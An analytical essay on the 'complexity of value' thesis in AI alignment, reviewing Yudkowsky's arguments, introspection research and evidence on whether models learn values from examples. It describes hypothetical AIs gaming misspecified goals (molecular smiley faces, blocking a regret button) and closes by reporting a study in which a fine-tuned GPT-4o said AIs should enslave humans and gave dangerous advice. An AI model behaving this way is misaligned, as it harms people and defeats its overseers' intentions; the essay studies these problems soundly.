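# Why goodness feels simple: introspection and underestimating the complexity of value

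## The argument and what it means for value to be complex

Complexity of value is the thesis that no short, directly written goal would make a powerful AI bring about good outcomes. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems bring about what people want, or ought to want. The thesis's best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued for it in essays from 2007 onwards and later on Arbital, an explanatory wiki. On Arbital, "value" is a placeholder for whatever people ought to want an AI to bring about.

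If the thesis is true, anyone who hopes to give an AI one plain goal is making a mistake. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Underestimating complexity of value because goodness feels like a simple property*, suggested where the mistake might come from. The brain computes how good or bad something is, and we are aware of the result as a single quantity but not of the computation behind it. His example is a universe filled with tiny agents, each experiencing the maximum amount of some very simply represented "pleasure". It feels like a simple fact that this is a bad version of happiness. But the boundary between good and bad versions of happiness depends on many other things that people value, and he thinks it is far more irregular than the boundary between red and blue objects. People who mistake the simple feeling for a simple boundary will expect that they can just tell an AI to produce the high-value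 happiness and not the weird low-value kind, or that it will learn the difference from a few examples, especially if it is clever enough to learn red and blue.

Yudkowsky offers this only as "one potential reason" for the error, and he cites no experiments. The explanation also assumes there is an error to explain. Some things feel simple because they are simple, so the case for a complicated boundary must rest on something other than the feeling.

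### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky had made that case nine years earlier with a story. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind but contains a small time machine. It keeps resetting time until an outcome the user has specified occurs. The user can also rank outcomes by giving each a different probability of a reset. An outcome with a lower reset probability is more likely to be the final one.

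The user's elderly mother is inside a burning building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, cannot go in after her. The device cannot take instructions in English, but it has scanners and some pattern matching, so the user identifies her with a photograph and sets the probability of a reset to fall as she gets farther from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air, quickly moving it away from the centre as the user specified. The device has an emergency button for regretted wishes, but it makes any future in which somebody presses the button extremely improbable, and a burning beam falls on the user before they can press it.

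The user could rule out explosions by adding a condition against outcomes that scatter the building's materials over too large a volume, but this time the mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Each new condition blocks one route and leaves the rest open. The user wanted her not only to live, but also to stay healthy and avoid trauma. It would be acceptable for the family dog to die fetching help, though better if it survived. Would it matter if a convicted murderer died trying to save her? Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because nobody can tell beforehand which of these judgements will be needed for the route the device takes.

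He thinks the first wish sounded safe because people don't even consider the plans they would find appalling. He compares them to some early biologists who predicted that selection among small groups would lead animals to restrain their breeding. The biologists had thought only of solutions they would have used themselves. When experimenters enforced that kind of selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

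The story supports something weaker than its conclusion. A device that searches through every physically possible future, with no notion of what its user cares about, is about the hardest case there could be for a short wish. Yudkowsky himself sets aside genies that are not very powerful or intelligent. Nor do two bad wishes prove that every short wish is bad. They do make it easy to see how a criterion can sound complete to its author and still omit nearly everything the author wants. (In 2024 he added a note that the essay concerns what a machine would have to want, as opposed to what it could understand.)

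### A long description

Complexity here means algorithmic complexity, also known as Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A million zeros in a row have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because it has no pattern to exploit and the program has to contain more or less the whole record. The choice of programming language changes the length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the object. For value, the object is the full set of judgements a person would make about possible outcomes. This set has finite complexity because brains are finite, but Yudkowsky claims that its complexity is still large.

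Yudkowsky's Arbital entry *Complexity of value* (April 2016) gives the fuller statement. It builds on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an AI of any intelligence can pursue almost any goal, such as making paperclips. Orthogonality alone does not make a good AI hard to build. If a program for doing the right thing were hardly longer than one for making diamonds, somebody could just write it. Yudkowsky adds three propositions that would together rule this out: intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility.

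Intrinsic complexity means that value consists of many independent facts, which no single simple rule generates. To make this plausible, he borrows a list of things that many people seem to value for their own sake, published by the philosopher William Frankena in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes it as one of the most comprehensive such lists suggested. Its eighteen entries include life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, a just distribution of goods, freedom, achievement, novelty and a good reputation. The list ends in "etc.", which LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, an older wiki entry, calls the tricky part because many more values may be missing.

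A sceptic could reply that several of these are only means to others. People want freedom, say, because it makes them happy. Yudkowsky tests such replies by asking what a very powerful agent would do if it cared only about happiness. A weak agent might well give people a little more freedom to cheer them up, but a powerful one would find whatever produces the most happiness and end up with a very large number of brains set to maximum happiness. Anyone who would prefer a free and slightly less happy world must want freedom for more than its effect on happiness.

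This is a fair argument that there are several goods, but it doesn't yet show that describing them takes a long program, because Frankena's list has fewer than a hundred words. Readers can understand such a short list because they already know what friendship is and which friendships are worth having. A program would have to spell that out. Yudkowsky expects this to make the program long, because he doubts that many of the terms on the list have short definitions that separate their valuable forms from their worthless ones.

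Yudkowsky illustrates the point with an imaginary conversation about "worthwhile happiness". An AI first proposes to fill the universe with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After some explanation and several sets of labelled data, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more explanation, a human in a simulated world. The programmer explains that beliefs should be true and that relationships should be with real people. The AI then asks what makes a relationship good, which none of the earlier answers settles. Yudkowsky calls this "a very bad example" that may still give the right intuition. He compares writing the definition by hand to writing a formal rule that recognises pictures of cats, which he considers impossible. The comparison is apt, but it can also be used against his argument, because machines learned to recognise cats from labelled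 pictures without anyone writing the rule.

### Counting strings

Incompressibility is the proposition that attempts to reduce human values to one elegant principle fail, and that no simple instruction will happen to produce good outcomes. The second claim is needed because some short goal might by luck lead to a world that satisfied human values, even if those values took a million bytes to write down. Yudkowsky's cautionary cases are Jeremy Bentham, who reduced value to pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who tried to reduce it to the compression of sensory information. He admits that there is no central demonstration that every such proposal must fail. He expects failure in advance because most strings of 1,000 bytes have no much shorter description, and he writes that fewer than 1 in 1,024 can be compressed to 990 bytes.

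A byte is eight bits, so there are 2^8000 different strings of 1,000 bytes, but only about 2^7920 programs of 990 bytes or less. Each program produces at most one string, so at most about 1 in 2^80 of the strings can have such a program, or roughly one in a million billion billion. The figure of 1 in 1,024 is therefore true but extremely loose. It equals 1 in 2^10, which is about what one would get for a saving of ten bits instead of ten bytes.

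The argument concerns strings picked at random, with every string equally likely. Human values weren't picked that way, so the argument is weaker than the larger number makes it look. Most long strings that people use can be compressed, including English prose, photographs and tables of planetary positions. The first thousand bytes of pi look patternless, but a program of a few lines can print them. All of these strings were produced by processes with some regularity. We can use the count as a guide to human values only if we know nothing about where those values came from.

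What is known about the origin of human values gives some support to both sides. Contributors to the older LessWrong entry suggest that natural selection turned many separate pressures into separate psychological drives, which persist whether or not they still serve their original function. If so, there is no reason to expect the drives to reduce to one another. This is a better argument for complexity than the count, because it concerns the process that produced the values. But natural selection is itself a simple process. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that a very small program, a machine with perhaps 100 internal states, could pick out value by re-running whole evolutionary histories until a species enough like humanity appeared. He excludes it because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species along the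 way. His official version of the thesis therefore covers only "viable and acceptable" ways of developing AI. That seems reasonable for an engineer. Still, if such a machine exists, human value is one of the rare compressible strings after all, even though nobody could or should run the short program that produces it.

The argument also has a philosophical gap, since Yudkowsky grants that nobody can establish the thesis for certain without first settling what makes anything valuable. A commenter under Wei Dai's *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010) observed that complex value fits well with moral anti-realism, on which value depends on what humans happen to be like, and simple value with moral realism. The commenter thought the forum far too confident in dismissing realism and simple value together, given that 56.3% of philosophers in the PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned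 towards realism and 27.7% towards anti-realism. Those percentages lend less support to simplicity than to realism, since a realist can believe in many irreducible moral facts, as W. D. Ross did. The LessWrong entry itself includes a narrower doubt, that perhaps only some of what people value is morally relevant and that part is manageable.

### Nearly right

The fragility of value is the claim that omitting a small part of a description of what is valuable could lose most or all of the value. Suppose an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes and an AI has 950 of them. Yudkowsky thinks the result could have 0% of the value rather than 95%, for example if the missing bytes contained the requirement that a conscious observer experience the life. The AI would then produce otherwise excellent lives that nobody experienced. The LessWrong entry compares this to dialing a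 friend's telephone number with nine of the ten digits correct, which does not connect the caller to somebody 90% similar to the friend. It also describes a future with every human value except novelty, in which people replay one optimal experience forever.

These numbers are illustrations, not measurements. How much value is lost depends on which 50 bytes go missing. A world without consciousness may have nothing worth having, whereas a world whose designers forgot about reputation might still be quite decent. The telephone number analogy is misleading here because every digit of a telephone number matters equally. It is easier to believe that value is fragile in a weaker sense, where some omissions would be ruinous and the person writing the specification may not know which. This problem becomes more serious the harder the AI optimises. In the story of the Outcome Pump, the user never specified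 that the mother should survive, and she died.

### Truth-finding and the "meta" exemption

Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not necessarily learn value by becoming good at everything else. He contrasts value with truth-finding, which he believes has a simple core: prefer simpler hypotheses, and prefer hypotheses that match the evidence. Natural selection shaped human ancestors to find fruit, avoid poisonous snakes and notice who was plotting against them. This gave them enough of that core for their descendants to work out general relativity, a problem very different from those hunter-gatherers faced. An AI trained on many different factual questions should generalise in much the same way. He thinks value is more like a machine with many independent gears, so an AI that has learned to act well on problems A, B and C may then act badly on D. He even thinks programmers should worry about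 an AI that seems to produce correct moral answers from nowhere, since it has more likely learned to say whatever makes them trust it.

The contrast is less clear than this suggests. Working out how the planets move took centuries of observation as well as two short rules, and the rules can be short because the rest of the information comes from the data. What people value is also a fact about the world that can be investigated, so a short rule for learning, given enough data about people, might produce a long and accurate description of value.

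The thesis leaves room for this because it denies only that a solution can be both simple and "non-meta", meaning a goal that states directly what the AI should bring about. In the comments under Arbital's *Complexity of value*, the page's author gave three examples of "meta" solutions: an AI that learns values from labelled data and asks about ambiguous cases, an AI that models what its users mean, and coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Each adds a step between the programmer and the goal. These approaches may not work, however. Contributors to Arbital noted that nobody knew a simple rule that would take in observations of humans and return their true values.

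With that exemption, value could be extremely complex and an AI could still learn it without much trouble. So the page on why goodness feels simple goes beyond the thesis it is meant to defend. Complexity is enough to make a short hand-written definition of good happiness fail, but showing that a few examples would also fail requires a further premise about how machines generalise.

### Whether the degree of complexity matters

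Yudkowsky believes that a good deal of policy depends on the complexity of value: how likely a moderately careful project is to succeed, whether to fear malicious builders more than well-meaning ones, and whether to build AIs that act on their own judgement or only ones that carry out orders. A commenter on Arbital's page thought the only distinction that matters is whether people's values are so simple, and people so sure of them, that they are ready to commit irrevocably to a concrete specification in the near future. In the commenter's view, people obviously aren't ready, and wouldn't be even if every human wanted only as much diamond as possible, which is about the easiest case imaginable. (According to Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, specifying an agent that would make as much diamond as it could is a difficult open problem, even with unlimited computing power.) Since people aren't ready,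 the commenter doubted that how complex their values are makes any difference to policy.

The reply on the page describes two situations within the second case that call for different plans. In the first, people are unsure only about humanity's best long-term destiny, and there are simple, robust ways to tell good outcomes from catastrophic ones when an AI does a modest task. An AI that follows orders without modelling human minds would then avoid the main difficulties. In the second, it is already hard to get an AI to paint all the cars pink without filling galaxies with pink cars, or to pause safely when someone presses the pause button. Even a modest, order-following AI then runs into the same difficulties.

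That answers the commenter, but the thesis is about a different quantity. The two situations differ in how hard it is to recognise a catastrophe during an ordinary task, which need not depend on how long a full description of human values would be. A safe way of getting the cars painted might fit on a page even if a full description of the best possible future ran to a billion bytes.

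## Why goodness feels like one simple quality

Yudkowsky argues that goodness feels simple because people notice their verdict on an outcome but not the many considerations behind it. There is good evidence that the brain computes something like a single value. Researchers disagree more about whether people are unaware of what goes into it. Nobody seems to have tested whether such unawareness makes people underestimate how hard it is to tell a machine what is good.

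### Unseen reasoning and cases nobody thinks of

Yudkowsky described the error in more detail in *Magical Categories* (2008), an essay against a proposal to teach machines about happiness from human faces and voices. He blamed two fallacies, one of which is underestimating the complexity of a concept that people developed for the sake of its value.

His example is the concept of a smile. Someone sorting artworks would probably say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is only paint. But if the same person were deciding what an AI should produce more of, they obviously wouldn't count a microscopic smiling face built out of molecules. The two judgments differ because the person wants the smiles for different purposes, and those purposes depend on many other values that the person consults without noticing.

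People also never go through all the borderline cases. Terri Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought in court over whether to keep her alive. Nobody in ancient Greece could go on living in that condition, so a Greek could have spent a lifetime telling the living from the dead without the considerations her case raised, and his concept of death would have felt complete. This seems to me a deeper problem than hidden reasoning, because some of the reasoning hasn't happened yet. Even someone who knew their own mind perfectly would not know how they will settle a question that has never come up.

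The other fallacy is anthropomorphic optimism, which means expecting a process very different from human thought to choose what a human would choose. Yudkowsky's example is again the biologists who failed to foresee cannibalism. In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, he explains their oversight by treating the brain as a search process that produces solutions its owner would rank highly. Members of a tribe that expects a food shortage might propose a limit of one child per couple. They would not think of having as many children as possible and then eating one another's daughters.

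Ignoring such plans saves time, but how low a plan ranks depends on who is ranking it. Natural selection, for example, doesn't exclude cannibalism the way a person would. People who imagine an AI producing smiles tend to imagine it making somebody happy, because that is how they would produce smiles themselves.

Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* raises a good objection to this account. If people could search only for plans they like, chess players could never anticipate an opponent's best move. It suggests that taking another's perspective requires a separate mental step, which people may skip when they feel warmly towards an AI. Even when they take that step, they find it easier to imagine an AI that hates them than one that wants tiny smiling faces, because our ancestors never met anything with such a goal. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any success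 at predicting an alien plan can be explained by the extra step.

The Arbital page also offers an explanation unrelated to how goodness feels, which is that people make an ordinary mistake in reasoning. They may notice that making someone happy produces smiles and not ask whether something else would produce more. If this were the whole explanation, people should change their minds quickly once somebody shows them an option that produces more. Arbital says, without giving data, that people resist more than this and that the cause is a political instinct to argue that whatever suits us also serves everyone else's goals.

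### Yellow and red

The English philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that good is a simple property that nobody can define, and he compared it to yellow. A physicist can say which vibrations of light make people see yellow, but those vibrations are not what people mean by the word, and nobody can explain the colour to a person who has never seen it.

Moore did not make the error Yudkowsky describes, which is to infer that good outcomes must be easy to describe because "good" has no parts. Moore distinguished the property of being good from the things that have it, which he thought were varied. He considered personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty the greatest of them. He also held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, which would make a description of good outcomes even longer. So he could accept that such a description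 is enormously long while insisting that the goodness these outcomes share is simple.

Yudkowsky uses red and blue objects as his comparison, but redness also feels simple despite its complex physical basis. Whether a surface looks red depends on how much light it reflects at each wavelength, on the lighting and on the surrounding colours. Physically different mixtures of light can look the same. A machine can still sort red objects from blue ones fairly easily, partly because colour cameras record light in three channels, roughly as the human eye does, which takes care of much of the task before training begins.

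One concept that is easy to teach and another that Yudkowsky believes is hard to teach therefore both feel simple, so we can't use that feeling to judge how hard a concept is to teach.

### A common scale in the brain

Many theories in economics and psychology assume that people reduce each option to a single number, its subjective value, and choose the option with the highest. This would let them compare things that have little in common, such as a drink and a sum of money. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, looked for such a quantity in 206 published studies with 3,857 participants, all using functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. For each point in the brain, they calculated the percentage of studies that had reported an effect within 10 millimetres, and compared it with the percentage expected if the reported locations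 were random.

Activity in two regions, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the anterior ventral striatum, mostly rose with subjective value. This happened when people faced a decision and when they received the outcome, and for money as well as for basic rewards. In other regions, such as the anterior insula, some studies found that activity rose with value and others found that it fell. Those regions may respond to anything striking, whether good or bad.

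This is respectable evidence for a common scale, although Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) warn in *Economic value in the Brain* that mixing very different tasks may distort which regions appear to be involved. It is less direct evidence about goodness, because the studies dealt with outcomes such as money, drinks, pictures and social feedback, and what someone would like to receive can differ from what they think would be good for the world. The scans also don't show whether people were aware of how they had arrived at a value, since the images could have been the same either way.

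### How well people know their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson's classic review *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In its best-known experiment, passers-by judged the quality of identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, when the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered, and people gave various other explanations.

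The stocking experiment shows that people can miss a cause of their own choice. But the cause they missed, a pair's place in the row, isn't something they value, whereas Yudkowsky is concerned with considerations that people would endorse if someone pointed them out. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also disputes the usual reading of the experiment, arguing that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to be about.

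Work by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) is more relevant. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes it, they asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, and afterwards rated their understanding lower. They had overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

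One possible reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024), is that people confuse knowing how to use a device, such as a zip, with knowing how its parts work. Something similar could easily happen with value, though this is only an analogy. Almost everyone can use the idea of a good friendship, and using it fluently may feel like knowing what a good friendship consists of.

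The most careful recent evidence on self-knowledge is more favorable. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), Americans made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of weights followed exactly the same pattern. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a third study that used films. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82.

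Observers who saw the same choices, and earned a bonus for accuracy, described the weights less well than the participants did, which suggests the participants weren't simply inferring the weights from what they had chosen. The participants' accuracy also surprised specialists. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation in the home studies, the mean guess was 0.44, and senior faculty guessed 0.32. Participants were less accurate in reporting how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified the whole method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

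People may do worse outside such tidy conditions. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024) compared the importance parents said they gave to seven features of schools with the weights implied by their choices, and found an average correlation of only 0.39. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.80, because it measures agreement across parents for each feature rather than across features for each person. But applying parents' stated weights would have changed about 16% of 2,828 choices in the same study.

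I think Morris and colleagues' findings rule out a crude version of Yudkowsky's explanation, in which people have hardly any idea what goes into their verdicts. The findings are consistent with a better version, in which people may know quite well that they care about friendship and honesty but have little idea how long it would take to spell out what counts as either. The experimenters had already picked nine attributes and scored every home on each, so participants could report all nine weights perfectly without having to say what makes a kitchen good. The better version also fits the finding that participants' scores on questionnaires about their own insight did not predict how accurate they were. People's feeling that they understand their choices is therefore a poor guide to whether they do.

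No published experiment seems to have tested whether the feeling that value is simple leads people to underestimate how hard it is to specify. Researchers could test this by adapting Rozenblit and Keil's method. They could ask people how well they can state the difference between good and bad happiness, have them write a rule, show them the strangest outcome that satisfies it, and then ask again. They would also need to compare the results with those for concepts that feel just as simple but are easier to specify. Otherwise, a fall in confidence might show only that people overrate their explanations of everything.

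### Perhaps value really is simple

These explanations treat the feeling that goodness is simple as misleading, but some philosophers think it is correct. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu (2023) defends the view that pleasure is the only good thing. He starts from the claim that introspection reliably shows people what their experiences are like. For instance, they use it to judge, correctly, that the experience of sound has volume, and they find in the same way that pleasure is good. He compares introspection to Galileo's telescope, which had proved reliable for viewing distant objects on Earth before Galileo pointed it at Jupiter.

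Sinhababu thinks other ways of forming moral beliefs are much less reliable. Societies have disagreed even about whether genocide is permissible, so the processes that produce most moral beliefs must often produce false ones. Evolution shaped those processes to help people survive and reproduce, which would not obviously make them accurate about morality. That leaves the belief that pleasure is good as the only one with a reliable source, so he concludes that pleasure is probably the only good.

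The stocking experiment doesn't undermine this argument, because it concerns the causes of people's choices and Sinhababu relies only on what experiences are like. His argument also challenges Yudkowsky's main example. If the tiny agents really feel pleasure, the conviction that theirs is a bad version of happiness comes from the kind of moral intuition that Sinhababu tells us to distrust.

The weak point is the step from "pleasure feels good" to "pleasure is good". Someone can accept that pleasure feels good to whoever has it but deny that introspection shows there ought to be more of it. Sinhababu answers with a second argument, which defines the good as whatever should please every possible being with moral feelings. He holds that a feeling should occur when it is accurate, and that it is accurate when it resembles its object, as a picture does. Pleasure resembles other pleasure, so everyone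 should be pleased by pleasure. But feelings don't obviously work like pictures. Fear of a bear is appropriate because the bear is dangerous, not because the bear is afraid. The claim that pleasure is the *only* good is even shakier, because it assumes there is no other reliable source of moral belief, and Sinhababu grants that one might be found.

Even if hedonism is true, a full statement of it may be long. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that a hedonist would still have to decide which physical systems feel pleasure, how to count duplicate minds and how to compare infinite worlds. A hedonist would also have to decide whether storing a bigger number in a computer's memory makes its pleasure ten times as valuable.

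That comment was a reply to a more general doubt from Wei Dai. Dai accepted that human psychology is complicated, but asked why all of that complexity should count as value. Some people with Tourette's syndrome curse at random, and some people become addicted to gambling very easily, but a good future doesn't seem to need either tendency. If people's real values are the ones they would endorse after long reflection, they might discard much of what now looks like value as mere behaviour, and what remained could be simple. This is a serious problem for the evolutionary argument for complexity, which explains why people have many separate drives but not why they should approve of them all.

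One commenter asked whether Dai would really give up boredom, or sympathy for other conscious people. Dai thought it possible. A future in which everyone enjoyed the same thing over and over seemed objectionable to Dai mostly because it looked too easy, and Dai suspected this reaction came from wanting to be seen as someone who likes a challenge. Another commenter replied that very few possible values are simple, so expecting a brain full of accidental detail to contain simple ones is like expecting the air in a room to stay in one corner. This argument has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's argument from counting strings, because it treats the result of reflection as a random draw when people who reflect on their values often look for simplicity.

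In a third reply, a commenter suggested that someone who feels that morality must be simple might lose that intuition after learning how human psychology can make complicated things seem simple. This is close to Yudkowsky's account of why goodness feels simple. That may be so, but Dai had just explained away the attachment to variety as a kind of showing off. If a psychological explanation is enough to discredit the intuition that value is simple, it should also discredit the intuition that boredom matters.

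Dai suspected that reflection would lead different people to different values, and that those who begin with a strong intuition in favour of simple values might well end up with them. If so, defenders of complexity could object that these people's plans would be bad by other people's standards, but not that they were wrong about their own values.

The disagreement affects what people should work on. Dai argued that if the right answer might be simple, somebody could perhaps find it within a few decades and write it directly into an AI. The commenter who had questioned hedonism's simplicity doubted this, because utilitarians had not produced a theory precise enough to put into code in some sixty years. Dai replied that utilitarians had little reason to try until recently.

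## Whether examples can teach a machine what is good

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to give machines good goals without defining happiness. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this learned ability into more intelligent machines as their basic emotions, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever the machines had been doing.

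Yudkowsky objected that a network trained on smiling people might also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile, and that a superintelligent AI could then fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused him of preferring drama to reason. He wrote that even simple networks can learn to tell smiley faces from human ones, and that Yudkowsky had imagined an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to see the difference.

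Hibbard was right that a network can learn this distinction from examples of both kinds. But somebody has to think of including tiny smiley faces and label them as wrong. Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* that seeing a difference between two pictures is trivial, since a program only has to compare the pixels. Nothing in the pictures shows whether the difference matters to the person who wanted smiles. (An AI might also know what that person wanted and not care, which is a separate objection.)

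The proposal would fail even with a perfect smile detector. A weak AI could get smiles only by pleasing people, so the proposal would seem to work, but a powerful AI could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. In 2004 Hibbard added that expressions of human agreement should reinforce the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky thought the AI would then mass-produce things that, by its own standards, resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms.

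### Counting concepts

Yudkowsky argues more generally that any set of labelled examples fits an enormous number of concepts. For example, there are 2^4 = 16 possible two-by-two-pixel black-and-white images. A concept either includes or excludes each image, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible concepts.

Suppose a teacher labels six of the sixteen images. Each of the other ten may or may not belong to the concept, so 2^10 = 1,024 concepts fit the labels. For any unlabelled image, 512 of these concepts include it and 512 exclude it. A learner that considered all the concepts equally likely would therefore have learned nothing about the unlabelled images from the six labels.

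Yudkowsky's example is an image 256 pixels on a side, which has 65,536 pixels. If each pixel has two possible values, there are 2^65,536 such images and 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts for classifying them. Without some preference among concepts, a learner would need a label for every possible image.

All real learners prefer some concepts to others, and these preferences make up their inductive bias. For example, a learner might consider only concepts of the form "this particular pixel is black" or "this particular pixel is white". For two-by-two images there are eight such concepts, and three well-chosen labeled examples are enough to identify the teacher's concept if it is one of them. But this learner can never learn a concept outside those eight, such as "exactly two black pixels". Whether examples can teach a machine what is good therefore depends mostly on whether the machine's preferences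 among concepts are like ours.

Examples might not be enough to teach a machine what is good. Yudkowsky retells an old story about a network that learned to spot camouflaged tanks from 100 photographs, though he could not trace the story and it may not be true. The network sorted another 100 photographs perfectly but did no better than chance in the army's own tests. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The second set of photographs didn't reveal this because it had the same difference in weather.

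### The case that machines learn well anyway

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks counting concepts is the wrong way to predict what trained networks will do. He argues that the count was just as large for every task networks have since learned, so Yudkowsky must have been too pessimistic about their inductive biases. When Turner asked a language model, an AI trained to predict text, about the molecular smiley face, it classified the case correctly.

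Chess is another awkward example for Yudkowsky, who in 2008 mocked the idea of training a neural network to play chess from winning and losing sequences of moves. Networks trained on records of games can now play chess. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, uses a neural network to judge positions, although it also searches through possible moves.

Turner is right that the count gives no reason to expect failure, because a suitable bias can make it irrelevant, as it does for the learner with eight concepts. But the count was never meant to show which bias networks have. The smiley face is also a weaker test than it was in 2006, because people have discussed it online ever since and the answer may be in a language model's training data.

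Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued more broadly in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that AI systems can easily learn human values from human text. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes says he might agree that training on people's ratings captures what adults prefer. His main objection is that their argument covers only AI trained in roughly the way language models are, and he expects the most powerful systems to be different. That limit is fair, but the leading systems are still language models.

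Katja Grace, another AI researcher, compared values with human faces in 2022. Faces are complicated, and a face that lacks only a nose is badly wrong, yet networks learned to produce convincing ones from photographs without anyone listing what a face needs. This is a serious problem for the fragility argument. The comparison works less well for an AI that optimises hard, because searching for the image that a face detector scores highest, rather than producing a typical face, can end in a pattern that people wouldn't recognise as a face.

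Kaj Sotala, who once defended a stronger version of Yudkowsky's view, came to doubt that value is a special case. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, he writes that hardly any concept can be fully described in a short sentence. An AI that could follow ordinary requests would already have learned many complicated, context-dependent concepts. An AI that took "make people happy" to mean putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be ignoring so much context that it should have failed much easier tests long before.

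Sotala still thinks values are harder to learn than most concepts, partly because people may use information that outsiders can't observe. He describes someone with almost no emotional empathy who believed until late in life that crying was a deliberate strategy for getting sympathy. This person was socially successful, even charismatic, despite completely misunderstanding what other people were doing. So a learner can fit years of examples with the wrong concept, although this person eventually worked out the truth after a partner broke down in their arms.

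### Which examples count

A modern language model may need very few labelled examples to recognise good happiness, but only because it has already been trained on trillions of words, many of them written by people praising, blaming and arguing with one another. Its success is not evidence against the complexity of value, because that text supplies so much information.

Earlier researchers tried to supply more of that information as labels. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of Delphi, a model built for moral judgement, trained it on 1.75 million human judgements, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, credit the later progress to training on internet-scale text, followed by training on instructions and human feedback. They asked models to list what a good analysis of a moral dilemma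 should consider, then compared these lists with lists written by professional philosophers. Three frontier models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. But a model with only three billion parameters covered 81%, so the test may not be very demanding.

Models' moral verdicts also mostly match people's. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short moral cases to human annotators and several models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of the cases. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.1% of the time, although matching a majority is easier than matching one other person.

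The reasons were less similar than the verdicts. In one case, a driver is supposed to pay at a toll booth but refuses because the car is stolen. Every annotator and every model rejected this excuse. Two of the three annotators called the theft irrelevant to the duty to pay, but all the models classified the excuse as morally wrong. Across the cases about duties and excuses, the annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, at 37.9%, whereas the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, but this difference is what we would expect if the models had learned a slightly different concept that agrees with ours on most ordinary cases.

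Unfamiliar cases are a better test. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 scenarios from earlier psychology experiments and changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, to alter the meaning. In one scenario, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all the scenarios, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 before the changes and at 0.46 to 0.64 after them.

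These results are weak evidence about current AI, because the four models were old or small even at the time of the study. The human ratings are also an imperfect standard. People gave an average of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection", so some of them had probably missed the change too. Still, the study shows that a model can agree almost perfectly with people on familiar cases and have a very different concept.

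### Bad code and bad conduct

Some of the best evidence about the concepts networks learn from narrow examples came by accident. For an earlier project, Betley, Tan and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code. When they asked it whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no. They then tested it on questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the model sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans, expressed admiration for Nazis or gave advice that could get someone killed.

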